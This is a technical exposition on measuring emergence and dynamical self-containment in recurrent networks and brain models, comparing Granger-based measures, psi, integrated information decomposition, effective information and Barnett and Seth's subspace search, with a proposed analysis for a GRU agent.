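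Unrecorded inputs can also make $Y$ appear to depend on the discarded units when it does not. If an input affects the discarded units one step before it affects $Y$, those units will predict $Y$ without influencing it. *From Granger causality to causal structure in dynamical systems* (2026) describes the general problem with a three-node system where a hidden node drives the other two and produces a spurious link between them. Conditioning on the inputs addresses this, but it also removes them as a source of noise.

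**Adding noise.** The analyst can instead run the network again and add a little independent noise to every unit at each step. The noise has to enter the update, since noise added to the saved recording would not pass through the dynamics. In a linear network with no other randomness, the size of the noise does not affect $F$, because halving it everywhere scales both determinants equally. It therefore makes sense to repeat the run at several noise levels and look for a range over which $F$ is flat. If $F$ keeps climbing as the noise shrinks, as in the table, something other than the added noise is driving the detail. If $F$ changes at high noise levels, the noise is probably pushing the network into a different regime.

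The relative amounts of noise do matter. If $e_2$ has twice the standard deviation of $e_1$, $F$ for $x_1$ at $b = 1$ is 1.61 instead of 0.69. Giving every unit the same noise is a reasonable convention, but a different one would change the values of $F$ and could change which variable looks most self-contained.

**Reporting lost explained variance.** The last two columns of the table differ by 9.5, 18.8 and 19.0 percentage points. This difference cannot diverge, because it divides the errors by the variance of $Y$. The rise in error variance that Cattafesta and colleagues use divides by the full model's error, so it can diverge, and it reaches 10,000 in the bottom row. Reporting the difference also requires no new runs. But the difference has no direct interpretation in terms of information, and for a variable with several dimensions it depends on how the analyst scales them.

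The loss also makes slow variables look more self-contained. With $a = 0.99$, the loss in the bottom row would be only 2 points, while $F$ would still be 9.21. The loss is the relevant number for forecasting $x_1$ one step ahead, and for that purpose the variable is close enough to self-contained. $F$ is the better measure of whether the network's other unit affects $x_1$ at all. Papers on deterministic networks should report both, along with the source and size of the noise, because values of $F$ cannot be compared without that information.

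## Predicting one's own future is not the same as being self-contained

A macroscopic variable's past can predict its future well even when knowing the microscopic activity would improve the prediction. A variable can also be self-contained but unpredictable, if neither its own past nor the microscopic activity helps predict its future. Neural network researchers often discuss both properties as *emergence*, although some popular measures of emergence detect neither reliably.

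### Four combinations in one network

A variable's *self-prediction* is the share of its variance that its own past explains. The two-variable network of the previous section, with $a = 0.9$, $b = 1$ and both noises of variance 1, contains both self-contained and non-self-contained variables, with examples of high and low self-prediction among each.

| Variable | Own past explains | Full past explains | $F$ | Predicts itself? | Self-contained? |
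|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.9\,x_1 + x_2$ | 81% | 81% | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| $x_1$ | 81% | 90.5% | 0.69 | Yes | No |
| $x_2$ | 0% | 0% | 0 | No | Yes |
| $x_1 - 9.47\,x_2$ | 0% | 9.5% | 0.10 | No | No |

Self-prediction alone does not distinguish $x_1$ from $0.9\,x_1 + x_2$. The white noise $x_2$ scores as high on $F$ as the one variable with an interesting law, so $F$ alone is not enough either.

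The last row is contrived, but it shows that a variable's own history can fail to reveal its dependence on another unit. At lag $k$, the persistence of $x_1$ contributes $9.47 \times 0.9^{k-1}$ to the autocovariance, and the delayed effect of $x_2$ on $x_1$ contributes the same amount with a minus sign. These cancel at every lag, so the variable's history looks like pure noise. Its next value still contains $0.9\,x_1 + x_2$, so someone who sees both units can forecast part of it.

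The two properties are parts of one total. Since $X$ determines $Y$, the information that the full history carries about the next value $Y'$ splits exactly:

$$I(Y'; X^{\text{past}}) = I(Y'; Y^{\text{past}}) + I(Y'; X^{\text{past}}\,|\,Y^{\text{past}})$$

The first term on the right is self-prediction in nats, and the second is the transfer entropy $F/2$. For $x_1$, the values are 1.18 = 0.83 + 0.35. Either term can be zero while the other is large, so one can't be inferred from the other. Some definitions add a condition to exclude cases like $x_2$. For example, non-trivial informational closure also requires the variable to carry information about the environment.

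### G-autonomy and G-emergence

Anil Seth proposed in 2008 to measure autonomy and emergence with Granger causality. As Barrett and colleagues summarise the idea, a variable $Y$ is *G-autonomous* with respect to a set of external variables $Z$ if its own past improves a forecast that already uses the past of $Z$. In the notation used here,

$$\text{G-autonomy} = \ln\frac{|\Sigma(Y\,|\,Z^{\text{past}})|}{|\Sigma(Y\,|\,Y^{\text{past}}, Z^{\text{past}})|}$$

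With $Y = x_1$ and $Z = x_2$, a forecast of $x_1$ from the past of $x_2$ alone has an error variance of 5.26. Adding the past of $x_1$ reduces the error variance to 1, so the G-autonomy of $x_1$ is $\ln(5.26/1) = 1.66$.

A macroscopic variable is *G-emergent* if it is both autonomous from its microscopic constituents and dependent on them. The dependence is the Granger causality from the constituents to $Y$, the same $F$ that is zero for a self-contained variable. Any score that multiplies autonomy by dependence therefore rises with $F$ and is zero for $0.9\,x_1 + x_2$, because that variable is self-contained. Seth's second condition, dependence, ensures that $Y$ is related to $X$, which is already true of any variable computed from the hidden state.

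A more basic problem with the autonomy condition is that every coarse-graining has zero G-autonomy when $Z$ is the full hidden state. The past of $Y$ is already contained in the past of $Z$, so adding it changes nothing and the two determinants are equal. No weighted sum of the network's units can therefore be G-emergent. This remains true if $Y$ includes independent measurement noise, provided the hidden state's present determines the probabilities of its future.

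In practice, a positive value means the analyst left out some units, used too few past steps, or chose a regression that could not express the true relationship. The survey *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023) lists dependence on the regression method as one weakness of the approach. It also reports that Seth tested the measure on a simulated flock, where the centre of mass helped predict the individual birds, but that he did not treat this as real causation from the whole to its parts. G-autonomy is still informative when $Z$ does not determine $Y$, for example when $Z$ is a different group of units.

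### The criterion ψ

In *Reconciling emergences*, Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020) replaced the full hidden state in this comparison with each of its units separately. They started from *partial information decomposition*, which divides the information that several sources carry about a target into three kinds. Redundant information is available from more than one source, unique information from only one, and synergistic information only from several sources together. They call a variable *causally emergent* if it carries information about the system's future that no single unit carries. "Causal" here means predictive, as in Granger's work.

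Computing the decomposition is hard for many units, so they also derived a simple criterion:

$$\psi = I(Y; Y') - \sum_j I(X_j; Y')$$

The first term measures how well the present $Y$ predicts the next $Y$. The sum adds up how well each unit by itself predicts the next $Y$. If $\psi$ is positive, $Y$ is causally emergent.

Their clearest example is parity. Suppose a network has ten binary units, and its next state is a random pattern that keeps the current parity (an even or odd number of ones) with 90% probability. The current parity then carries 0.53 bits of information about the next parity, and no single unit carries any, so $\psi$ is 0.53 bits. Parity is also self-contained in this network, because once the current parity is known, the exact pattern adds no information about the next parity.

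In general the two properties come apart in both directions, as two networks from earlier sections show:

| Variable | $F$ | $\psi$ in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the independent slow and fast modes | 0.067 | 0.010 |
| $2x_1 + x_2$ in the two-unit network | 0 | −0.18 |

The criterion passes the sum of the two modes, even though knowing the modes separately improves the forecast of that sum, and it rejects $2x_1 + x_2$, which is exactly self-contained. This variable carries 0.83 nats about its next value, less than the total of 0.67 from unit 1 alone and 0.34 from unit 2 alone. Because the units are correlated, much of their information is the same, and the total counts it twice.

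Rosas and colleagues acknowledge the double counting and treat a negative $\psi$ as inconclusive. In their simulated flock of ten birds, the criterion was not met when the birds avoided one another only weakly. The centre of mass predicted itself well, but the individual birds' scores added up to more. The criterion also depends on which quantities count as units. Replacing the activations with an invertible set of weighted sums leaves $F$ unchanged but can change the sign of $\psi$. If $Y$ is itself one of the recorded quantities, $\psi$ cannot be positive.

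A stronger objection is that $\psi$ can be positive when the parts of a system do not interact, and can be higher than when they do. Liardi, Sas and colleagues (2025), in *Simple physical systems as a reference for multivariate information dynamics*, analysed a row of randomly moving particles joined by springs. The spring forces cancel in the average position, so the average is self-contained however stiff the springs are. In a long row, $\psi$ for the average is positive even without springs, and it falls as weak springs become stiffer.

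The reply is that only the sign of $\psi$ is meaningful in the theory. Liardi and colleagues accept this and suggest calling the average "statistically autonomous", a property they connect with self-containment. That defence does not apply to studies that use the size of $\psi$ as a score.

The criterion also needs controls. The journal version of *Reconciling emergences* points out that an autocorrelated time series passes trivially even if it is unrelated to the system. For this reason, its analysis of a monkey's reaching movements used the wrist position decoded from 64 electrodes instead of the measured position. The decoded position had $\psi$ = 1.275 over 8 milliseconds. Shuffling the wrist positions in time gave a significantly lower $\psi$, so autocorrelation and smoothing alone did not explain the result.

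### Integrated information decomposition

An analyst must propose a variable before using $\psi$. *Integrated information decomposition*, or ΦID, instead tests whether a system can support any emergent variable. It applies the division into redundant, unique and synergistic information to the system's future as well as its past. For two units, this gives 16 terms, one for each pairing of four kinds of source with four kinds of target.

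The terms that start from synergy measure what the whole predicts beyond what its units predict individually. Rosas and colleagues split them into *downward causation*, where the whole predicts individual units, and *causal decoupling*, where it predicts collective properties. They proved that a system has a causally emergent variable exactly when the total synergy is positive. This result establishes whether such a variable exists but does not identify it.

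Researchers disagree about how to define redundancy. One common rule sets it equal to the smaller of the amounts of information that two units carry separately. For example, if two independent units each keep 0.9 of their value at every step, each carries 0.83 nats about the future of the pair, and together they carry 1.66. Under this rule, the pair has 0.83 nats of redundancy and 0.83 nats of synergy, even though the units neither interact nor correlate.

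Liardi and colleagues found the same even split for independent particles. With two particles, they found that stiffer springs lowered the synergistic share, and concluded that synergy under this rule may measure how much the parts complement each other more than how they interact. As a partial remedy, they restarted the particles from a maximally random state, which removes existing correlations. Stiffer springs then increased the synergistic share over short periods. An analyst could run the same intervention on a trained network.

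### Effective information

Erik Hoel's measure, *effective information*, is defined using such an intervention. The analyst imagines setting a system to each of its states with equal probability and calculates how much information the chosen state carries about the next one. The analyst does this for the microscopic states and again for the macroscopic ones. Causal emergence occurs if the macroscopic value is higher.

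Suppose a system has four states. Each of the first three leads to any of those three with probability 1/3, and the fourth always leads to itself. The effective information is 0.81 bits. If we group the first three states as A and call the fourth B, then A always leads to A and B always leads to B, so the macroscopic effective information is 1 bit and the gain is 0.19 bits.

The grouping is self-contained, but the gain comes from a change in the distribution of states. Under the microscopic intervention, A occurs three times as often as B, and the letter carries 0.81 bits about the next letter, exactly as much as the full state does. The value rises to 1 bit only because the macroscopic intervention makes A and B equally likely. Without such a change, no gain is possible, because a summary of a state cannot carry more information about the next summary than the full state carries about the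 next full state.

Liu, Yuan and Zhang (2024), in *An Exact Theory of Causal Emergence for Linear Stochastic Iteration Systems*, solved the case of a linear network with matrix $W$ and noise covariance $\Sigma$. For a macroscopic variable with one row of weights $L$, the gain in effective information per dimension is

$$\Delta J = \ln\frac{|G|}{|\det W|^{1/n}} + \ln\frac{|\Sigma|^{1/(2n)}}{(L\Sigma L^{\mathsf T})^{1/2}}, \qquad G = LWL^{+}$$

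where $L^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse, a substitute for the inverse that every such $L$ has. Liu and colleagues begin from the condition $LW = GL$, which defines a self-contained variable. But the pseudoinverse returns a value of $G$ whether or not the condition holds. In the two-unit network, both the plain sum and $2x_1 + x_2$ get $G = 0.9$ and, with weights scaled to unit length, the same gain of 0.20. Only $2x_1 + x_2$ actually obeys the law that $G$ describes.

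Halving all the weights adds another 0.69 to the gain without making the variable easier to predict. Liu and colleagues address this by limiting the size of the weights so that interventions at both levels cover a similar range.

Rosas and colleagues object that equal probabilities give weight to transitions the system may never make, and that researchers rarely know the microscopic rule. The second objection matters less for a trained network, whose rule is known exactly, but the first still applies because most arbitrary settings of 64 activations would be unlike anything in a real episode. Comolatti and Hoel (2025), in *Consilience in Causation*, compared more than a dozen measures of causation and found that macroscopic descriptions can give stronger causes across them. This is evidence that causal emergence is not a quirk of one formula, but it does not make the gain a test of self-containment.

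The measures therefore make different comparisons:

| Measure | What it predicts | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| $F$ | The macroscopic variable | Its own history, with and without the full history |
| G-autonomy | The macroscopic variable | The history of other variables, with and without its own |
| $\psi$ | The macroscopic variable | Its present value against the units added up one by one |
| ΦID | The whole and its units | All units together against single units |
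| Effective information | Each level's own next state | The macroscopic level against the microscopic one, after an intervention |

### Emergence and reward in trained agents

Pigozzi and Levin applied ΦID to the feed-forward and GRU agents described earlier. They trained each type of agent with two learning algorithms and ten random seeds per combination, for a total of 40 runs per world, each a million steps long. The paper gives the checkpoint interval as 5,000 steps, but the total of 50,400 episodes implies 21 checkpoints per run, which fits an interval of 50,000 steps.

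The calculation assumes Gaussian data, so Pigozzi and Levin first replaced each unit's activations with normally distributed values in the same rank order. Afterward, 28.53% of units still failed a normality test. The transformation makes almost any set of values without repeats look normal, so these units probably took the same value many times. The transformation also works on one unit at a time, so it cannot make the units *jointly* Gaussian, as the formulas require.

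They then computed the mutual information between all pairs of units one step apart, used it to split the 64 units into two groups, and averaged the activations within each group. They applied ΦID to these two averages and took the sum of downward causation and causal decoupling as the score.

The paper prints the mutual information of two Gaussian variables with correlation $\rho$ as $-(1-\rho^2)/2$. This cannot be right, because it is negative for every correlation below 1 in magnitude, and mutual information is never negative. The general Gaussian formula that Liardi and colleagues give reduces to

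$$I = -\tfrac12\ln(1-\rho^2)$$

At $\rho = 0.9$ this is 0.83 nats, while the printed expression gives −0.095. The paper's formula for entropy also lacks its minus sign, so both may be typesetting errors. If the analysis used the printed expression, pairs of units would still rank in the same order, but the terms of the decomposition would be wrong. Pigozzi and Levin have published their code, so readers can check which expression the analysis used.

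To compare emergence with learning, they summarized how the score changed over time with features such as its trend and number of peaks, and compressed these to two dimensions. They fitted a linear model that predicted reward from the two dimensions, and took the cosine between the direction of increasing reward and the direction in which the agent's description had moved overall. A value of 1 means the two directions are the same.

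| World | Alignment over the whole course |
|---|---|
| LunarLander | 1.00 |
| Pendulum | 0.99 |
| BipedalWalker | 0.86 |
| Ant | 0.49 |
| Walker2D | 0.35 |
| Crafter | −0.95 |

Alignment from one step to the next was almost zero, averaging at most 0.03 in any world. The overall scores were significantly higher than those of random projections but not significantly different from those of five standard measures, such as entropy and autocorrelation. They also did not differ between GRU and feed-forward agents. In Crafter, which resembles Minecraft, the direction was reversed. Pigozzi and Levin suggest that agents there spend more time on early exploration.

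A random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) predicted final reward from the first 20% of training. In all six worlds, it predicted better with the emergence features than with the best single standard measure. The emergence features did worse than all five standard measures combined in four worlds, equally well in one and better in one. Adding them to the five measures improved prediction in three worlds and did not worsen it in the other three. Pigozzi and Levin conclude that emergence summarises information spread across the other measures. They do not claim that it causes learning. If the forest learned from all 40 runs of a world together, it may have gained some accuracy by recognising which algorithm had produced a run.

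None of this shows whether either average is self-contained. The calculation compares the pair of averages (the "whole") with the two averages separately (the "parts"), and uses the 64 units only to compute those averages. Averages with equal weights are also unlikely to be self-contained, since even the two-unit network needs weights of 2 and 1. The paper does not name its redundancy rule, but under the rule of the smaller amount, even two averages that evolved independently would have a positive score.

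### Breeding networks for prediction and for emergence

*Evolving reservoir computers reveal bidirectional coupling between predictive power and emergent dynamics* (Tolle, Luppi and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing a specific variable. A *reservoir computer* is a recurrent network with fixed internal weights, in which training adjusts only a linear readout. The paper's network had 100 units, wired according to a map of the connections between 100 regions of the human brain. Its tasks used six three-variable chaotic systems, including the Lorenz system, a simple model of atmospheric convection.

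Each network received 500 steps of a test series, then forecast the next 1,000 by feeding its own output back as input. The output consists of three weighted sums of the 100 activations, so it is a macroscopic variable $Y = LX$ of scale 3. Tolle and colleagues calculated $\psi$ for this variable.

They then used an evolutionary algorithm to adjust five settings, including the strength and density of the connections. They ran ten populations of 100 networks for 3,000 generations. When they selected for low forecast error, $\psi$ rose in every population, partly because the output predicted itself better and partly because single units predicted it less well. When they selected for high $\psi$, forecast error fell, apart from brief spikes. The first result held in all six systems, and the correlation between error and $\psi$ also appeared in randomly connected networks.

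Three further experiments support the link:

- **Random settings.** Among 4,000 networks with randomly chosen settings, the median probability that a forecast succeeded, given a positive $\psi$, was above 0.8 in every system. In four of the six systems, forecasts without a positive $\psi$ usually failed.
- **More training data.** Fitting the readout of one network to more data, from 10 steps up to 2,000, lowered its error and made a positive $\psi$ more likely.
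- **Shuffled readouts.** Randomly rearranging the trained readout weights lowered $\psi$ by 3.5 standard deviations in a network selected for accuracy and by 6.0 in one selected for $\psi$. In the latter network, trained readouts nearly always had a positive $\psi$ and shuffled ones never did.

The shuffled readouts are the best evidence, because they show that a weighted sum of these units does not automatically have a positive $\psi$. The success rates are weaker evidence than they appear, because a forecast that stayed at each variable's mean would also count as successful. A forecast passed if its average error, measured in standard deviations and with less weight on later steps, was below 1, and the mean forecast would score below 0.66. Success therefore shows little more than that the output stayed within a plausible range. The results based on the error itself do not have this weakness.

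Tolle and colleagues expected harder tasks to rely more on emergence, but they found no consistent pattern using two measures of complexity. Selecting for emergence in one system sometimes helped in the others. They concede that they have not proved causation, because no intervention changes emergence alone and the selection may have acted on a hidden factor that affects both emergence and accuracy. Selecting for the size of $\psi$ is also hard to interpret, because the size has no agreed meaning.

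A positive $\psi$ means that the output predicts its own future better than the single units do when their contributions are added up. The sum of the slow and fast modes does this too, but it is not self-contained. Testing for self-containment requires the missing comparison with all 100 units together. That test would be easy to set up because the trained readout weights already provide $L$. But the network has no noise or outside input while forecasting, so $F$ would diverge unless the analyst added noise or reported lost explained variance instead.

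An accurate forecaster's output might well be nearly self-contained. The three Lorenz variables determine their own next values, so an output that reproduced them accurately would nearly do the same. The output would then follow the Lorenz system's law, which the readout had learned to copy.

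## Searching for the most self-contained variables

A trained readout provides a set of weights $L$ to test, but for most of a network's activity nobody knows which weighted sums to try. One can instead vary $L$ systematically and look for the smallest dynamical dependence $F$ at each scale. Barrett and colleagues suggested this idea in 2010, and in *Dynamical independence*, Barnett and Seth (2021) turned it into a working search for linear state-space models. They propose reporting the best variables at every scale with their values of $F$, including scales where $F$ never reaches zero.

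### The space of candidates

Recombining the rows of $L$, for example by replacing two rows with their sum and difference, leaves $F$ unchanged. The search therefore only has to distinguish between subspaces, each consisting of all weighted sums of the rows of a given $L$. The $m$-dimensional subspaces of an $n$-dimensional space form a smooth surface called the *Grassmannian*, and specifying a point on it takes $m(n-m)$ numbers.

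With two units and scale 1, each subspace is a line through the origin, and a single angle identifies it. An angle of 180° gives the same line as 0°, so the search space is a circle. In the two-unit network from earlier sections, $F$ varies around the circle like this:

| Angle | Variable | $F$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | Unit 1 | 0.019 |
| 27° | $2x_1 + x_2$ | 0 |
| 45° | Sum | 0.015 |
| 90° | Unit 2 | 0.092 |
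| 135° | Difference | 0 |
| 165° | $0.97x_1 - 0.26x_2$ | 0.027 |

The landscape has two valleys that reach zero, at the two left eigenvectors, and a ridge on either side. Larger systems have the same kind of landscape in more dimensions. Nine variables at scale 6 give 18 dimensions, and 100 variables at scale 50 give 2,500. Barnett and Seth found no tractable formula for the low points, so they search numerically.

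### The search step by step

The analyst first rescales the activity so that the innovations are uncorrelated and have variance 1, which simplifies the formula for $F$. Barnett and Seth's search then runs as follows:

1. Choose a random subspace, for example by filling an $m \times n$ matrix $L$ with normally distributed random numbers. Orthonormalise the rows, meaning that they end up with length 1 and at right angles to one another.
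2. Mutate $L$ by adding a random number to every entry. These numbers have mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, the step size, which starts at 0.1.
3. Orthonormalise the rows again. This leaves the subspace unchanged but stops the weights from growing without limit.
4. Compute $F$. If it is no higher than before, keep the mutated matrix. Otherwise go back to the old one.
5. Multiply $\sigma$ by $e^{0.8\gamma}$ after a success or by $e^{-0.2\gamma}$ after a failure, where $\gamma = 1/\sqrt{m(n-m)+1}$.
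6. Repeat from step 2 until $\sigma$ or $F$ falls below $10^{-8}$, or until 10,000 steps have passed.
7. Start again from a new random subspace, typically 100 times per scale.

Suppose a run on the two-unit network starts at unit 1, with $L = (1, 0)$ and $F = 0.019$. A mutation adds 0.02 to the first weight and 0.13 to the second. After rescaling to length 1, the weights are (0.992, 0.126). $F$ falls to 0.012, so the search keeps the new weights and raises the step size from 0.1 to 0.176. One success offsets four failures, so the step size holds steady when one mutation in five succeeds. Very small mutations would succeed about half the time but make little progress, and very large ones would nearly always fail.

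Orthonormalising does not remove all the redundancy, because rotating the rows within their subspace changes $L$ but not $F$. Standard optimisers that evolve a population of candidates failed to converge, apparently because the population spread out along directions in which $F$ does not change.

Each evaluation of $F$ requires solving a Riccati equation, which is slow for models with many latent dimensions. Barnett and Seth therefore begin with a cheaper *proxy cost*:

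$$F^* = \sum_{k=0}^{r-1} \big\| L C A^k K M^{\mathsf T} \big\|^2$$

The squared double bars mean the sum of the squared entries. The products inside them, where $M$ is the same as before, must all be zero for $Y$ to be self-contained, so $F^*$ is zero exactly where $F$ is zero. The matrices $CA^kK$ do not depend on $L$, so the computer calculates them once and then only has to multiply.

When they are not zero, $F$ and $F^*$ can rank variables differently. In the two-unit network, unit 1 and the sum have different values of $F$ but the same $F^*$, 0.0325. In simulations, however, the low points of $F$ lay close to those of $F^*$, so minimising $F^*$ first gives the main search a good starting point. Barnett and Seth report that this makes the whole search about ten times faster.

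### Nine variables with a known answer

To check the search, Barnett and Seth built an autoregressive model whose self-contained variables they could work out in advance. The model used seven past time steps, and its nine variables formed three modules: 1 and 2, 3 to 6, and 7 to 9. Within each module, every variable influenced every other. The only nonzero coefficients between modules were those from variable 1 to variable 5 and from variable 4 to variable 8.

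The first module receives no input from outside, so variables 1 and 2 together are self-contained. Variables 1 to 6 are also self-contained as a group, because the link from 1 to 5 lies inside it. With seven past steps, both groups are self-contained only because of the zeros.

Barnett and Seth ran 100 searches at each scale from 1 to 8. They found zero dependence only at scales 2 and 6, in the two subspaces they expected. Most runs converged within 1,000 to 3,000 steps. Without the proxy, the full set took about 40 minutes on a 12-core workstation. At scale 6 many runs found the true minimum, but others stopped in *local minima*, where any small step increases the dependence even though lower values exist elsewhere.

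Barnett and Seth compared the subspaces found by different runs using *principal angles*, which generalise the angle between two lines to subspaces of any dimension. Runs that ended with equal $F$ had generally found the same subspace. Some local minima could also be explained by the wiring. At scale 5, one lay close to variables 1, 2, 7, 8 and 9, a group whose only incoming link is from 4 to 8. This is why they keep the local minima instead of treating them as failed runs.

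The search used the true coefficients, so the demonstration shows that the optimiser works when the model is exactly right. With a fitted model, estimation errors would turn the zeros into small numbers, making scales 2 and 6 harder to tell from their neighbours. The coordinates also made the answer unusually easy to read. If the recorded variables had been nine mixtures of these, the search would have found the same subspaces, but with seemingly arbitrary weights on all nine mixtures.

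### Speed and size

In 2021, the search could handle about 20 variables at every scale in under 24 hours on a workstation, or about 100 with the proxy. Barnett and Seth did not yet have a formula for the gradient of $F$, which gives the direction of steepest descent. In *Capturing the emergent dynamical structure in biophysical neural models*, Milinkovic, Barnett and colleagues (2025) used such a formula to replace random mutations with gradient descent. On a laptop, 100 runs per scale for a model of five variables took about four seconds. For recordings from 46 brain regions, the search took about two hours per person.

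They also describe a version that avoids the Riccati equation altogether. After the rescaling, $F$ equals an average over frequencies:

$$F = \frac{1}{2\pi}\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \ln\big|L\,S(\omega)\,L^{\mathsf T}\big|\,d\omega$$

Here $S(\omega)$ is the matrix of power spectra and cross-spectra, which the analyst computes once from the fitted model. With this version, 100 runs at each scale from 2 to 10 for 68 brain regions took 90 to 120 minutes per person on a computing cluster. The 2021 times covered every scale, so they are not directly comparable. Barnett offers ssdi, a MATLAB toolbox for the search, on the web page *Dr. Lionel Barnett*.

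### Five simulated brain regions

In their main experiment, Milinkovic and colleagues simulated a brain network with five nodes, each reproducing the average activity of 150 excitatory and 50 inhibitory neurons. They varied the strength of the coupling between nodes and the amount of noise over 20 values each. For each of the 400 combinations, they simulated five seconds of activity, discarded the first half second, fitted a linear model to the rest, and searched for the most self-contained variables at scales 2 and 3. They repeated everything with the connections between nodes removed.

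In the connected network, the lowest $F$ the search found was highest along a band where coupling and noise increased together. The variables there were also the easiest to interpret. Milinkovic and colleagues measured the angle between each node's axis and the best subspace, where a small angle means the node contributes strongly. Along the band, the best variable of scale 2 consisted mostly of nodes 4 and 5, and the best variable of scale 3 mostly of nodes 1, 2 and 3. Elsewhere, the contributions looked random.

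The least self-contained optima therefore had the clearest structure. In the disconnected network, any group of nodes is self-contained, so $F$ was close to zero everywhere and the search had no basis for selecting one group over another. Strong noise masks the coupling and brings the connected network close to the same condition. Milinkovic and colleagues also suspect that the low values at high noise come from variables that are mostly noise. Reporting how well each variable predicts itself would have settled whether this is the case.

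The statistical support is stronger at scale 3 than at scale 2. When they compared contributions in the connected and disconnected networks across all 400 settings, nodes 1, 2 and 3 clearly contributed more at scale 3. At scale 2 only node 4 did, with $p = 0.023$, which would not be significant after correcting for testing five nodes. They suspect a hidden bias in the optimiser, which should choose every pair of disconnected nodes equally often but may not. Users can check for such a bias by running the search on a model of identical, unconnected units.

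### How often the runs agree

The number of runs that reach the same subspace is itself informative. In *Emergent multiscale organisation of neural dynamics fragments in anaesthesia*, Milinkovic, Seth and colleagues (2026) searched recordings of electrical brain activity from 14 people, first awake and then under one of three anaesthetics. They used 46 brain regions, scales 2 to 9 and 100 starts per scale. They measured agreement as the share of pairs of runs that ended in practically the same subspace.

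Under propofol and xenon, the best variables were more self-contained than in the waking state, but the runs agreed less often. Under ketamine, the variables were less self-contained, and agreement did not fall significantly. A low $F$ can thus come from one dominant variable or from many unrelated ones that are about equally good. In the second case, presenting the variable from the best run as the network's macroscopic variable would be misleading.

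Milinkovic and colleagues tested whether $F$ had changed by comparing the 100 minima from each person's waking model with the 100 from the same person's anaesthetised model, treating the runs as independent samples. This can overstate the evidence, because the 100 runs in each set search the same fitted model and inherit its errors. Using 1,000 runs would make the result look more significant without adding any brain data. Their supplementary tests use people, rather than runs, as the samples. In these tests, the change from wakefulness differed between xenon and ketamine at every scale, but propofol did not differ significantly from either.

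### Trained networks

No one appears to have published an application of this search to a trained recurrent network or agent. *Dynamical Reversibility and A New Theory of Causal Emergence based on SVD* (2024) noted that researchers had so far applied the framework only to linear systems. The later applications on Barnett's publication list are to simulated and real brains. Milinkovic and colleagues describe their study as limited because their simulated network performed no task, and they suggest testing networks that do.

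Researchers who study trained networks mostly use other tools. For example, *Emergence of hybrid computational dynamics through reinforcement learning* (2025) summarises the hidden state of a network trained on a decision task by its first principal component. *Reproducible macroscopic dynamics in a closed-loop human-AI learning system* is probably the most similar work to this search. It tests a two-number summary on new data, but does not choose that summary by minimising its dependence on the full hidden state.

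### How to run the search on a GRU

All the parts of a full analysis exist, so we can describe how it should go, using an agent whose GRU has 256 units as an example.

**Recording.** The analyst freezes the weights, runs the agent in many different mazes or levels, and saves every hidden state and input. In a noiseless network, $F$ stays finite only if the inputs vary or a little noise is added. The analyst then divides the episodes into three groups, for fitting, choosing settings and final testing. Each episode stays whole, because splitting it would put nearly identical neighbouring steps in different groups. The analyst usually has to drop the first steps of each episode to make the activity roughly stationary, but this also removes whatever the network computes only at the start.

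An autoregression on 256 units with five past steps has 327,680 coefficients. On 30 principal components it has 4,500, so some reduction is hard to avoid. One risk is that the reduction can delete a variable worth finding. In *Reproducible macroscopic dynamics in a closed-loop human-AI learning system*, a two-number summary kept 91.7% of the full hidden state's score on the response task. The activity left after subtracting everything the summary could predict kept 91.5%. An analyst who discarded either part would have lost a lot of information about the task without noticing it in the score.

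The second danger is that the reduction can make a variable look self-contained when it is not, because $F$ then measures dependence only on the detail that remains. In the earlier network where $x_2$ drives $x_1$, the $F$ of $x_1$ is 0.69, but it would be zero if the reduction had removed $x_2$.

Fitting a low-order state-space model to all 256 units does not avoid this problem. A model with 40 latent dimensions and 256 units has pure-noise variables with $F = 0$ at every scale up to 216, and the search would find them.

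**Fitting the model.** The analyst uses the second group of episodes to choose the model order. If the order is too low, the model leaves out weak or slow modes. If the discarded detail influences $Y$ through one of these modes, $F$ will be too low. A linear model also misses nonlinear influences.

A reasonable starting point is 100 starts at each scale from 1 to 10. Each run minimizes the proxy first and then $F$ itself, and principal angles are used to group the results into distinct minima. Self-prediction should be reported alongside $F$ for each minimum, because the variables with the lowest $F$ may be noise. Setting a minimum level of self-prediction before the search is safer than discarding unwanted results afterwards. The search returns weights $L$ on the rescaled components. If $P$ is the 30 × 256 matrix of principal component weights and the innovation covariance is $\Sigma = GG^{\mathsf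 T}$, the weights on the original units are $L\,G^{-1}P$.

With the weights fixed, the analyst validates $Y$ by training two forecasts of it on the earlier episodes, one from the history of $Y$ alone and one that adds the history of all 256 units. The analyst then compares their errors on the final group of episodes. This is the real test of whether $Y$ is self-contained, because it restores the detail that the reduction removed. The larger forecast needs a penalty on large coefficients. Without one, it would fit noise and do badly on new episodes, which would make $Y$ look self-contained even if the units held useful information.

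A second search on fresh recordings of the same network should also find nearly the same subspace. Networks trained from different random starts can't be compared by the angles between their variables' weights, because unit 17 in one network doesn't correspond to unit 17 in another. The analyst can instead feed both networks the same inputs and check whether the variables rise and fall together.

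### Random subspaces and untrained networks

Random subspaces of the same scale show typical values of $F$ in the fitted model. This is a weak control, since a search for low values will find lower ones than random choice in almost any system, including an untrained network. Random subspaces are more useful for interpreting the weights. For a random subspace of dimension $m$, the squared cosine of the angle to any one axis averages $m/n$, which is 0.1 at scale 3 in 30 components. Milinkovic and colleagues use the exact distribution of this squared cosine, a beta distribution with parameters $m/2$ and $(n-m)/2$, to test whether a brain region contributes more than chance would explain.

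An untrained network with the same architecture and its initial random weights is a better control. The analyst should feed it the inputs that the trained agent received, because its own actions would lead it to different places and so to different inputs. The analyst then has to repeat the whole analysis, including the reduction, the choice of order and the same number of starts. If the untrained network yields variables with equally low $F$ and equally good self-prediction, training did not create them. They may come from the GRU's gates, which let units change slowly, or from regularities in the inputs. Comparing $F$ alone would be unfair to the trained network, because a network that quickly forgets everything has a low $F$ nearly everywhere.

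### How searching inflates success

Searching for low estimates of $F$ favours variables whose true $F$ is low, but also variables for which sampling errors hide a dependence. For autoregressive models, one can calculate part of this effect. With 30 components, scale 2 and five past steps, the test for a variable chosen in advance has $5 \times 2 \times 28 = 280$ degrees of freedom. The search adjusts $2 \times 28 = 56$ numbers to make $F$ small, which leaves 224 degrees of freedom if a truly self-contained variable exists and the search finds it.

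In a recording of 10,000 steps, the average estimate for such a variable falls from 0.028 to 0.022. The 5% threshold for declaring a dependence should fall too, from 0.032 to 0.026. An analyst who keeps the old threshold will wrongly call some variables self-contained. With only one past step, no degrees of freedom are left, so the search can often reach an estimate of exactly zero whatever the data.

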